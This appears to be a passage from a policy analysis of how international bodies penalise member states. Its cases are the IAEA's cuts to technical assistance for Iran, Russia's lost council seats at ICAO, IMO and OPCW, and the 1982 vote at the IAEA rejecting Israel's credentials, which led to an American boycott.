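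The Agency's staff then reviewed 55 projects in which Iran was or could be involved, and compared the purpose of each with the Council's list. They counted work as "safety" if it might directly protect people or the environment from radiation, which covered nuclear plants, waste and transport. They allowed security projects on the same basis. If a project had several purposes, they would examine each request from Iran separately.

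| Outcome | National projects | Regional and interregional projects | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 22 | 33 | Cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease, groundwater around Tehran |
| Continue only for approved activities | 1 | 11 | 12 | General scientific training, nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 3 | 7 | 10 | Planning future nuclear power, radiation treatment of cable and wire |

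Five of the ten projects that the Agency stopped were about management and strategy, such as helping members to design better IAEA projects. Three concerned the future development of nuclear power, one the organisation of a new nuclear technology centre, and one the treatment of cable and wire. None had enrichment, plutonium extraction or heavy water as its stated aim. The staff rejected them because the Council had listed the permitted purposes, and even harmless work had to stop if it fitted none of them.

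The twelve partly restricted projects probably carried more risk, because general training and instruments can be used for many purposes. One dealt with new materials, and the staff ruled out composites that could have both military and civilian uses. Two others, on nuclear plant safety, could continue if they excluded heavy-water plants.

The cuts began before the Board voted. Four days after the Council's resolution, ElBaradei promised to limit assistance to what the resolution appeared to allow. By February his staff had put the ten projects on hold, along with three fellowships, one place on a training course and 15 purchases and shipments. Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran* reported that a group of developing countries that included Iran resisted Western pressure for cuts. But the Board approved ElBaradei's list by consensus on 8 March, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to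 Iran* (2007). UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) counted 22 suspended projects because it included the twelve that could partly continue.

Some governors had also wanted to know whether Iran had used earlier assistance to advance its nuclear development, but the paper did not address this, as Arms Control Wonk's *What's One TC Project Among Friends?* (2007) pointed out. This omission weakens the argument that the cut was a necessary precaution, although the governors still had to carry out the Council's decision.

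The cuts had no visible effect on enrichment. ElBaradei (2007), in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors*, said that Iran had not stopped enriching as the Council required. Soltanieh said that the programme was "indigenous and independent" and would continue. The restrictions ended only when the Council lifted its earlier resolutions through resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, more than eight years after the Board's vote. Iran remained a member of the Agency throughout.

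### Iran since the return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231's snapback mechanism allowed parties to the deal to bring back the old resolutions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to block the sanctions' return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and the old resolutions came back into force at the end of the month.

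Resolution 1737 is one of them, so its limits on assistance apply again. It is unclear how the Agency has applied them to its current projects in Iran. The resolution lets a Security Council committee ask the Agency what it has done to comply, but Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the UN sanctions committee as paralysed a year after snapback. The Board could also cut assistance on its own authority, because it has found Iran in breach and referred it to the Security Council. The referral concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

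The sanctions have also made it harder for Iran to use its membership. Iran still had its seat and vote in September 2026, when its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was due to address the General Conference. But the United States opposed exempting him from the sanctions, and Iran said Austria had revoked his visa (Murphy, 2026, *Iran protests as US prevents its nuclear chief attending IAEA meeting*).

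Iran's cooperation with inspectors has suffered more. A law suspended cooperation after the June bombing, but in September 2025 Iran and the Agency reached an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) explained that the accord was fragile because it had no timeline and Iran no longer trusted the Agency. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned that Iran would treat the accord as over if UN sanctions returned (Michigan Public, 2025).

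Iran moved to suspend the accord after snapback. In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution telling Iran to cooperate fully and account for its enriched uranium. The vote was 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran replied that the vote had nullified the accord, Iran International reported. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

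By November 2026 the Agency still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 and could not check Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of American attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The Agency's only inspections that quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). At the Board on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador said they were blaming the victim, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

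The limits on assistance probably did not cause this loss of access. Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for three months before the sanctions returned, and in November 2026 it gave the military threat as its reason. But Araghchi had warned that the return of sanctions would end the accord. When the Security Council limits assistance as part of a larger package, the Agency may lose access because of the other measures.

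### Whom a cut hurts, and how much hold it has

A cut most directly hurts the people who use the assistance, such as patients, farmers and laboratory staff, who rarely have any say over a secret nuclear programme. This is the best reason for sparing medical projects. In 2007 the Agency continued a project to test newborn babies for a thyroid disorder that can cause intellectual disability. Stopping it would not have slowed enrichment. Medical exemptions probably also make a cut easier to pass, because governors can support it without appearing to punish the sick.

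Safety projects protect people in other countries too, since radiation from a badly run reactor can cross borders. Iran's neighbours benefit if its nuclear regulator is competent, whatever they think of its government. The Agency therefore kept helping the regulator in 2007 and advising on the safe start-up of Bushehr.

However, these exemptions protected most of Iran's projects, which left little to cut. A government determined to enrich uranium could easily do without workshops on project design. Removing the exemptions would hurt more people but would probably not put much more pressure on the government.

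Cutting assistance also puts little pressure on a state that receives little of it, as North Korea's case shows. Developing countries have good reason to be wary of the measure, because a rich member can commit the same breach and lose nothing.

The best argument for cutting assistance is that the Agency should not risk contributing to a weapons programme. If inspectors cannot tell what a state is doing with its nuclear material, the Agency has good reason to stop training the state's scientists in relevant skills, even if the state's policy does not change. On this view, the most useful part of the 2007 decision was the screening of training, instruments and materials, while stopping the management projects achieved very little.

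The main argument against cutting assistance is that the state may retaliate by leaving the Agency or restricting inspectors. North Korea did both in 1994, while Iran stayed in the Agency after 2007. Two cases are too few to show why they reacted differently, though North Korea had already tried to leave the NPT, and Iran kept most of its projects. The risk is hardest to justify when a state receives little assistance but still admits a few inspectors, because a cut would then give the Board very little leverage and could end valuable access.

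## Removing a state from the council or the meeting room: Russia after 2022

Cutting technical assistance would have done Russia little harm, because it exports nuclear technology and rarely needs an international agency's help to obtain it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments that wanted to reduce its standing in technical bodies targeted its seats on governing councils and its access to meetings. In large organisations they voted it off the council, and in some smaller ones they excluded it from the work altogether. They did neither at the IAEA, partly because of the Statute's rules for choosing Board members.

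### Three lost council seats

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans those weapons. The members of each organization elect a smaller council to supervise its work between full meetings. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO council in 2022 and on the other two councils in 2023, and it failed in every later attempt to return.

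FlightGlobal reported the 2022 ICAO result, and ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) record the 2025 votes. The IMO figure comes from *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat*, in the trade publication Ships & Ports. Russia's totals at the OPCW come from the Russian state news agency TASS, in *Russia voted off OPCW Executive Council* and the agency's reports on the next two elections.

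| Election | Candidates | Seats | Russia's votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO 2022, first part | 11 | 11 | 80 | 86 |
| ICAO 2025, first part | 11 | 11 | 87 | 93 |
| ICAO 2025, second part | 13 | 12 | 62 | 93 |
| IMO 2025, leading shipping states | 11 | 10 | 87 | A place in the top ten |
| OPCW 2023, Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 65 | 66, and a place in the top three |
| OPCW 2024, Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 56 | More than North Macedonia's 86 |
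| OPCW 2025, Eastern Europe | 5 | 3 | 51 | More than Ukraine's 99 |

ICAO elects its Council in three parts. The first is for states of chief importance in air transport, the second for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the third for geographical balance. ICAO's published rules let each state mark as many names as there are seats, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting. The first part had a seat for every candidate in both 2022 and 2025, but Russia lost each time because only about 47 percent of the voters marked its name. Each of the other ten candidates won at least 147 votes in 2022 and 154 in 2025.

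The defeat left one seat empty, and in 2025 Russia asked for another ballot to fill it. Under ICAO's rules, if too few candidates reach a majority, "there shall be another ballot" among the unsuccessful ones. ICAO's legal director replied that the rule doesn't cover a single loser, because it refers to unsuccessful "States" in the plural, and that the Assembly had fixed only a maximum number of seats. The Assembly had reached the same conclusion in 2022. Russia objected that the Assembly had said then that it was not setting a precedent, but the Assembly's president ruled against Russia, and the Assembly upheld the ruling by a show of hands.

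Russia's reading was at least as natural as the director's, since "shall" sounds mandatory and rules often use the plural to cover a single case. Russia was also only six votes short, so a second ballot could have changed the result.

Russia then stood in the second part and asked the Assembly to move the empty seat there. The legal director said this would require suspending several rules and reopening nominations, and Russia lost another appeal. Without the extra seat, delegates could vote for only 12 of the 13 candidates, so anyone who voted for Russia had to leave out another candidate. This limit may explain much of Russia's fall from 87 votes to 62. The Assembly moved the empty seat to the third part, where 15 other or returning candidates competed for 14 places.

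At the IMO, unlike at ICAO, Russia's opponents needed a rival candidate. The organisation reserves ten of its 40 Council seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services. Russia received 87 of 170 votes, according to Ships & Ports. That bare majority would have won it an uncontested seat at ICAO, but ten other states received more votes. They included Liberia and Panama (IMO, 2025), whose flags many foreign-owned ships fly.

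The OPCW says it divides its 41 Executive Council seats among regions and gives Eastern Europe five. If a region agrees on one candidate for each seat, its candidates run unopposed. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, from Germany's Permanent Representation, explains that the Eastern European group could not agree on a list in 2025. OPCW members therefore voted, and Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine beat Armenia and Russia.

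In 2023 Russia fell one vote short of the majority required for a seat on the OPCW Executive Council. One more vote could at best have tied it for the last seat, because three other candidates had reached the majority and filled the seats. One of them, Poland, received 123 votes, according to gov.pl's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023).

### Why nobody had to prove a breach

Governments must show a persistent violation to suspend a member of the IAEA, but in a council election they need only prefer another candidate or, at ICAO, leave a state's name unmarked on the ballot. Voting at ICAO is secret and governments don't have to give reasons, so Russia had no accusation to rebut and could contest only the voting procedure.

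Governments could also vote the same way without agreeing on which complaint against Russia mattered. In 2022 some objected to the war itself, and others to Russia's conduct in aviation. Western governments said Russia had illegally confiscated hundreds of foreign jets, which it denied, and it had closed its airspace to airlines from 36 countries in response to sanctions (Malay Mail, 2022). By 2025 the ICAO Council had also condemned Russia for disturbing satellite navigation signals, which Russia denied too, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025).

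The 2022 Assembly also passed judgment on Russia's conduct, in a separate decision from the election. Its Resolution A41-2 concerned Russia's "infractions" of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. ICAO's *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly* (2023) drew every member's attention to that resolution. The election rules did not require such a resolution, and the Assembly could have adopted it and still re-elected Russia.

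An election is also much easier for a state's opponents to win than a vote on suspension. In the first part of the 2025 ICAO election, 97 of the 184 voters withheld their support from Russia. Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, they would have fallen well short of the 123 votes needed to suspend it if all 184 had voted for or against. They could have won only if many of Russia's supporters had abstained, which would have lowered the number of votes needed. In an ICAO election, a state that submits a ballot without marking a candidate's name makes it harder for that candidate to reach a majority.

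A secret ballot protects governments that do not want to offend either side. A delegate can promise to vote for Russia and then not do so, or publicly criticize Russia and still vote for it. Outsiders cannot tell which governments changed their minds between one election and the next.

The drawback of excluding a state by election is that it receives no reasons and no conditions for its return. Lithuania's government said in 2023 that OPCW members had rejected military aggression and violations of the chemical weapons treaty (Lithuania's Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*). Russia's foreign ministry instead blamed Western "financial and economic blackmail" and threats, as China Daily reported. The secret ballot makes it impossible to tell which account is right, although there was lobbying. Britain's transport department said it had campaigned to keep Russia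 off the IMO Council, according to MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025). Buscemi calls such a defeat an unfriendly act rather than a penalty, which describes its legal form better than its purpose.

Before the 2025 vote, Russia told IMO members that it took an active part in all the organisation's bodies and that the IMO was abandoning its impartiality (Saul 2025, in *Russia fails to win back seat on UN shipping agency's governing council*). But Russia was behind on its contributions, and Ukraine called its candidacy incompatible with maritime law, according to World Ports' *Russia Loses Bid to Rejoin IMO Council's Top Category*. In an election, governments could weigh arrears, shipping and war together without deciding whether any of them justified a penalty.

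### What the lost seats cost

Russia remained a member of all three organisations, with a vote in the full assembly and the same duties as before, but it lost its vote in the smaller groups that make many of the decisions. At ICAO, the Council adopts the technical standards for international aviation, and Russia has had no vote in the Council since 2022.

The Council also decides disputes between members. It ruled against Russia over flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. Even with a seat, Russia could not have voted on the case, because the Chicago Convention bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties. But the ruling gave Russia another reason to distrust a council on which it had no seat. In November 2026, Russia's foreign ministry called some of the Council's decisions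 politicised and cited the MH17 case, according to *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

The ministry was commenting on an election that Russia had not entered. An amendment to the Chicago Convention had enlarged the Council from 36 to 40 seats in June 2026, and an extraordinary Assembly met in November to fill the new ones. *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that Ethiopia and Türkiye each won 133 votes, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110. *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, linked joint opposition from Ukraine, the United States and Europe to Russia's decision not to stand. Russia may simply have expected to lose again after two defeats.

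The next regular election is in 2028, so Russia will probably have been off the Council for at least six years by then. But council seats come up for election on a fixed date. Russia could return without the Assembly repealing anything or agreeing that it has reformed, and a small shift in votes would be enough.

Support for Russia has not recovered elsewhere, however. Its vote at the OPCW fell at each of the three elections. In November 2026 it won no seat on the International Telecommunication Union's council or on the board that oversees the union's radio rules, according to UNN's *РФ не получила мест в руководящих органах Международного союза электросвязи* (2026).

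### Shutting out experts and central bankers

A state that loses a council seat can still send its experts to working groups and exchange data with other members. In 2022, three smaller bodies also stopped Russia from taking part in this work.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), based in Copenhagen, brings together marine scientists from about 20 countries and advises governments on how much fish they can safely catch. After an 18 to 1 vote in March 2022, it barred Russian delegates and experts from its activities. The ban caused an immediate problem in the Barents Sea, where cod move between Norwegian and Russian waters and scientists need surveys from both sides to estimate the stock. ICES stopped advising on that stock, and Norwegian and Russian research institutes took over the work jointly.

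Russia lost its part in the science used to set fishing limits across the north-east Atlantic, while ICES lost Russian scientists and data, and its role in managing an important fishery. The cod assessment continued only because Norway kept working with Russia outside the organisation. If Norway had refused, both countries would have had to set their catches with worse information.

The Nuclear Energy Agency in Paris, a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), suspended Russia in May 2022. Its members share safety research, nuclear data and computer codes. The suspension removed Russia from that exchange and ended the other members' regular contact with Russian engineers who run large fast reactors, a type that few countries have built. Russia had joined the agency in 2013 but had never belonged to the OECD, so it had few allies there. Because the agency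 does not carry out safeguards inspections, its members could exclude Russia without weakening the monitoring of nuclear material.

The members of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel are central banks rather than governments. In March 2022 the bank suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services, meetings and other activities, and said it would follow the applicable sanctions. Its members therefore did not have to decide whether Russia had broken the bank's own rules. The suspension deprived the Russian central bank of a place to hold reserves and a seat at the regular meetings of governors, and left other central banks without a routine way to talk to the Russians about financial risks.

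These exclusions went further than the election defeats partly because the bodies have different members. North Atlantic and OECD countries dominate ICES and the Nuclear Energy Agency, and most of them were already imposing sanctions on Russia. Many of ICAO's 193 members were not. Russia's opponents there could keep it off the Council with a little over half of the voters, but their majority was far smaller than the 18 to 1 majority at ICES.

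### Why Russia kept its seat at the IAEA

Ukraine has also called for limits on Russia's rights at the IAEA. Its complaint there is unusually direct, because in March 2022 Russian forces seized and then occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. The day before the seizure, the Board had condemned Russia's actions in Ukraine by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and it later called on Russia to leave the plant. Those resolutions did not remove any of Russia's rights. Russia kept its vote in the General Conference and sat on the Board for 2025–26.

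Russia could not lose its seat on the IAEA Board the way it lost the others, because the full membership does not elect it to that seat. Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight listed regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. Designated members serve for one year and can be designated again indefinitely, whereas elected members serve for two years and cannot be re-elected for the next term.

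The General Conference has no vote on these designations. A majority of its members could only recommend to the governors that Russia be left off the Board. The governors could in principle decline to designate Russia by a simple majority, since the Statute neither defines "most advanced" nor requires them to explain their choice. They did something similar in 1977, when they dropped South Africa from its designated seat.

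Passing over Russia would be harder to justify on technical grounds. Russia builds reactors at home and abroad, enriches uranium and has decades of experience with fast reactors, so few people could seriously argue that ten other members are more advanced. If those ten included no Eastern European country, the governors would also have to name another country in the region as more advanced than Russia to fill the place reserved for Eastern Europe. Other designated members have reason for caution, because a Board that ignored the test for Russia could later ignore it for them.

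The chemical weapons treaty contains a weaker version of this protection. One of Eastern Europe's five council seats should go, "as a rule", to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. The words "as a rule", which have no equivalent in the IAEA's test, allow exceptions. The criterion would presumably favour Russia, but the members left it off the council three times in a row.

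Suspension would remove Russia from the General Conference, but Ukraine would first have to show a persistent violation. The long occupation of a nuclear plant meets the test of persistence far more easily than Israel's single raid did. Identifying the provision that Russia has broken is harder. Russia can obstruct the safeguards agreement covering Zaporizhzhia, but it is not a party to that agreement, which is between Ukraine and the Agency. Ukraine could rely on the UN Charter, but only if governments accepted the broad reading of the Statute that Western members rejected in the 1980s.

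The Agency also has a practical reason to avoid a break with Russia. Since September 2022 it has kept a small team of experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant to report on safety, and they can reach the plant and move around it only with the cooperation of the Russian forces that control it. Suspension could make that cooperation harder to get. Ukraine also has a strong interest in keeping the experts there.

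## Winning the vote: Israel at the IAEA, 1981 to 1983

On the morning of 24 September 1982, Iraq and its allies failed to suspend Israel from the IAEA because suspension required a two-thirds majority, the same rule that makes Russia hard to suspend. That afternoon they had the Israeli delegation's credentials rejected by a single vote, using a procedure that required only a simple majority. The United States walked out and stopped paying its dues, which hurt the Agency much more than the vote had hurt Israel.

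### A penalty and a deadline in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israel said Iraq had been on the verge of making nuclear bombs to use against it. Sweden's delegate replied that building a research reactor was not an armed attack, so Israel could not claim self-defence.

On 12 June the Board condemned the raid. It recommended that the Conference stop Israel's technical assistance and consider suspending its membership rights. The assistance had been worth about $145,000 in 1980, according to the US State Department. A week later the UN Security Council also condemned the raid and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

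Iraq wanted Israel expelled, which the Statute does not allow. Many of its partners in the Group of 77 thought expulsion would make it harder to bring Israel under safeguards, so they changed the demand to suspension, which attracted more support. Iraq rejected a milder text from the European Community, which would have asked the Board to consider no more assistance for Israel for the time being and to look for ways of giving Iraq more.

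American diplomats tried to assemble what they called a "blocking third". Abstentions do not count, so they needed governments that disliked the idea of suspension to vote against it. Western Europe and its usual partners did not have enough votes, and several Latin American governments were about to abstain. The United States lobbied in their capitals and warned that it would leave the Conference and reassess its place in the Agency if Israel were suspended. It won over enough of them to block the resolution.

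Iraq's side then replaced suspension with a promise to consider it in 1982 if Israel had not complied with the Security Council's resolution. The Conference adopted this version as resolution 381 on 26 September, with 51 votes in favour, 8 against and 27 abstentions. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982) shows how the change helped to win votes. Venezuela, Peru and Ecuador voted in favour despite objecting to the clause on suspension, and Panama said it did so partly because the question had been put off. Most Western governments could abstain without risking Israel's immediate suspension. If the same 51 states had voted for immediate suspension, at least 26 others would have had to vote against it to block it.

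Resolution 381 cut off Israel's assistance at once and did not explain how Israel could get it back. The deadline applied only to suspension. The resolution committed the Conference only to consider suspending Israel in 1982 if it refused safeguards, though the State Department summarized this as a decision to suspend.

### The morning of 24 September 1982

In December 1981 American officials expected a calmer Conference the following year, provided Israel was not involved in new violence. But Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, and a massacre of Palestinians in Beirut refugee camps took place a few days before the vote. Several delegates raised the massacre in the debate. Israel had also not placed all its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

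The motion to suspend Israel won 43 votes to 27, four short of the 47 it needed for a two-thirds majority. It would have passed if four opponents had changed sides, or if 11 of the 16 states that abstained had voted for it. It would also have passed without gaining any votes if six opponents had abstained, since 43 is more than two-thirds of 64. Five of the opponents were Latin American (Chile, Colombia, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay), so abstentions by those five and one other state would have been enough.

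Many of the states that abstained agreed with the opponents about the law. According to the IAEA's record of the morning, Venezuela said it abstained because only the Security Council and the UN General Assembly could punish a breach of the UN Charter, and because a suspended Israel would be freer to do as it pleased. Brazil, Peru, Austria and Ecuador gave the same explanation, adding that they did not condone the raid. Abstaining let them avoid appearing to defend Israel.

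Even a two-thirds vote would not have ended the legal dispute over the Board's recommendation and the words "persistently violated".

### The afternoon: a tie and a late vote

The Conference approves a report on delegates' credentials at each session. In 1982 its General Committee, a smaller group of delegates, examined the credentials and listed Israel's as in order. Iraq's delegate said he was surprised, because the committee had split seven to six against accepting Israel's. He proposed an amendment to accept every delegation's credentials except Israel's.

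According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the roll call was tied at 40 votes to 40, with 6 abstentions, and the president, Mr Siazon of the Philippines, announced that the amendment had failed. At Iraq's request, the secretary read out how each country had voted. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been present during the vote and wanted to vote in favour.

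Siazon asked the Agency's legal director, Mr Herron, for advice. Herron recalled that the Board had accepted a late vote the year before, from a governor who returned to the room before the ballot ended. He argued that a defect of form should not deprive a state of its sovereign right to vote, and advised counting Madagascar's vote. The American delegate objected that Siazon had already announced the result. He argued that adding a vote would reopen the ballot, which required a two-thirds majority.

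Siazon acknowledged that the UN General Assembly accepted late votes only until the result was announced. He nevertheless followed Herron's advice and ruled that the vote was valid. The United States appealed to the Conference, which could overturn the ruling by a simple majority, but lost 37 to 40.

| Vote on 24 September 1982 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
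| Suspend Israel | 43 | 27 | 16 | 47 | Failed |
| Reject Israel's credentials, first count | 40 | 40 | 6 | 41 | Failed |
| Overturn the ruling on Madagascar's vote | 37 | 40 | 9 | 39 | Failed |
| Reject Israel's credentials, with Madagascar's vote | 41 | 40 | 6 | 41 | Passed |
| Adopt the amended credentials report | 41 | 39 | 5 | 41 | Passed |

Israel's defenders could have won the appeal. Ecuador, Mexico, Romania and Venezuela had voted against rejecting Israel's credentials, but they abstained on whether to count Madagascar's vote. If all four had backed the appeal, it would have passed by 41 to 40 and the amendment would have failed.

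Mexico then voted for the amended report. If it had voted against, the vote would have tied again and the report would have failed. Mexico did not explain its vote. It may simply have wanted to approve everyone else's credentials, because the report covered all delegations.

The lower threshold mattered more than any change of opinion. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment rejecting Israel's credentials would have needed 54 votes rather than 41. It won two fewer votes than suspension had that morning and met much more opposition, since ten states that had abstained on suspension voted against it. Turkey, which had voted to suspend Israel, abstained because it considered credentials a separate matter.

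Herron's advice is hard to defend. The governor in his example had voted before the ballot ended, whereas Madagascar's delegate spoke after hearing that the vote was tied and knew that he could decide it. The Dutch delegate asked twice how late a vote could be added. Siazon finally told him that the question was academic because the Conference had already upheld the ruling.

Iraq's delegate said that the delegate from Madagascar had been in the hall during the roll call and had told the Secretariat that he would vote. If officials had missed him, refusing his vote would have unfairly punished his country for their error. But any such mistake should have been corrected before the president announced the result. Even France, whose delegate objected to nothing else in the proceedings, said that accepting a vote afterwards was unprecedented.

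### Whether rejecting credentials amounts to suspension

Iraq argued that Israel had annexed Jerusalem and the Golan Heights and was occupying the West Bank and Gaza, so its government could not represent the people who lived there. It compared Israel with South Africa, whose credentials the Conference had already rejected. Morocco's delegate defended the result by saying that the Conference had followed its own rules and the majority had won.

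The opponents replied that checking credentials is a clerical task, in which a committee confirms that the right authority has signed a delegation's papers and does not judge the government's conduct. The United States added that every member has a right to be represented at the Conference, and that only a two-thirds vote can remove that right. Denmark's delegate said that the Conference had in effect suspended a member by a simple majority. Canada's delegate called this a "devious means" of achieving what the Conference had rejected in that morning's vote.

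Legal scholars disagreed about the practice too. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations*, which condemns it, cites three who had defended some version of it in South Africa's case at the UN. One of them, Dan Ciobanu, thought the General Assembly could validly reject a delegation's credentials but could not bar it from taking part on that basis. The Assembly had followed this approach between 1970 and 1973, when it rejected South Africa's credentials but let its delegates keep their seats. Another, Edward McWhinney, thought the Assembly could consider whether a government represented its people, but not unrelated breaches of the Charter. His test might allow Iraq's argument about occupied territory, but not a punishment for bombing a reactor.

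The opponents had the better case. Even if Israel's government could not speak for the occupied territories, nobody else claimed to represent Israel itself, so rejecting the credentials left Israeli citizens without a delegate too. Governments that objected to the occupation could have accepted the credentials and recorded a reservation, as seventeen did the following year.

But a single rejection takes away much less than suspension. It lasts only for that session and does not affect membership or the right to apply for assistance. The danger is that a majority could reject a state's credentials at the start of every session, so that the state never spoke or voted in the Conference, even though two-thirds of the members had never agreed to suspend it.

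### The American boycott

The vote had little practical effect on Israel. Its delegation had already taken part in all but about the last hour of the session, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. Israel remained a member, and members had already cast their ballots for the new Board that afternoon.

The American, British and Italian delegates announced that they were leaving. According to *Nuclear walkout*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial published the following month, 15 countries joined the Americans. The United States, which normally provided about 26 percent of the Agency's budget, also suspended its payments while it reconsidered its participation. By February 1983 it owed $14.5 million, a hundred times the yearly assistance that the Conference had withdrawn from Israel.

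The United States meant its boycott to change how the Agency behaved. The U.S. State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982) records that Under Secretary Kennedy told a meeting of American officials on 2 November that the basic problem was to change attitudes in the Secretariat and among most members. He saw no prospect of a full return that month. Two weeks later, Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, told the UN General Assembly that American participation was vitally important (*71st Plenary Meeting*, United Nations, 1982). He also asked for an agreed approach to credentials across the UN, so that technical organisations would no longer have to fight over them.

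The boycott also threatened work that the United States valued. The Agency had enough money to run until November 1983, but its officials expected budget cuts and slower safeguards work if the Americans stayed away. American national laboratories did much of the research on better inspection methods. A congressional source warned that their teams would break up if funding did not arrive by April. Four former American representatives to the Agency called the vote illegal but opposed leaving the Agency or refusing to pay.

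In December 1982 Congress made $10 million available on condition that the Board certify that Israel could participate fully in the Agency. Israel had never lost its membership, so the Board could certify this without changing anything. But Senator Robert Kasten, who had written the condition, had not said what form the certification should take to satisfy him. American officials hoped that a letter from Blix would be enough. A developing country's ambassador doubted that the Board would hold a formal vote in Israel's favour, since half its members were developing nations and the ban on assistance was still in force.

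President Reagan decided to end the boycott in February 1983 (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (5)*, 1983). Congress's condition did not require the Conference to admit it had been wrong or to restore assistance to Israel. If the boycott achieved anything, it made governments think harder before trying the same thing again.

### How the threat worked afterwards

Signs of this appeared within weeks of the walkout. At the International Telecommunication Union's meeting in Nairobi in October 1982, Arab states proposed excluding Israel. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, threatened to leave the meeting and withdraw funding. The members rejected the proposal, according to JTA's *State Department Pleased That Itu Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982). At the UN General Assembly, 43 members dropped a planned challenge to Israel and instead sent the president a letter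 recording their reservations about Israel's credentials.

In October 1983 Iran asked the IAEA's Conference to reject Israel's credentials again. Norway, speaking for the five Nordic countries, moved that the Conference take no action on the proposal. The American delegate warned that his country would leave the meeting and suspend its participation in the Agency if Iran succeeded. The Nordic motion passed by 52 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions. It probably helped that countries could support the motion without approving of Israel. Egypt and Nigeria both voted for it and said their reasons were purely procedural.

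Iraq's delegate gave the best evidence that the American threat mattered. In the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he says the only reason Iraq was not calling for Israel's expulsion was that the United States had threatened to destroy the Agency by withdrawing. But other things had also changed. A year had passed since the killings in Beirut, and Israel had told the UN Secretary-General in writing that it had no policy of attacking nuclear facilities.

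The threat did not protect Israel from lesser penalties. Later that afternoon the Conference adopted a resolution setting out further sanctions against Israel, by 49 votes to 24 with 17 abstentions. Iraq insisted that these had nothing to do with suspension, but the Netherlands objected that they would deprive a member of activities normally associated with membership. The 49 votes were just enough for a two-thirds majority, whether or not the resolution needed one. In 1985 another motion for sanctions fell short of two-thirds, which averted an American walkout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*.

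The United States could now block measures against Israel that might otherwise have won a majority, a power the Statute gives to no member. It had this power because it paid about a quarter of the budget; a boycott by a small contributor would have had little effect. The Americans said they were defending the Agency against politics, and they had a good legal case over the credentials. But in February 1983 a member of the Agency's staff told The Christian Science Monitor that the walkout had led to "much more" politicking. Using its dues to protect an ally also made it easier for others to dismiss the United States' legal arguments as a cover for protecting Israel.

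### Israel's rights in 2025 and 2026

The dispute returned after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Iran and several partners, including China and Russia, submitted a resolution to the General Conference. The resolution condemned the attacks as a violation of international law and reaffirmed that states must not attack or threaten peaceful nuclear facilities.

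The United States lobbied against the resolution. Speaking anonymously, Western diplomats told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that the Americans had raised the possibility of cutting the Agency's funding if the resolution passed and the Agency moved to curtail Israel's rights. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had already complained publicly of American threats and of pressure through the Agency's budget.

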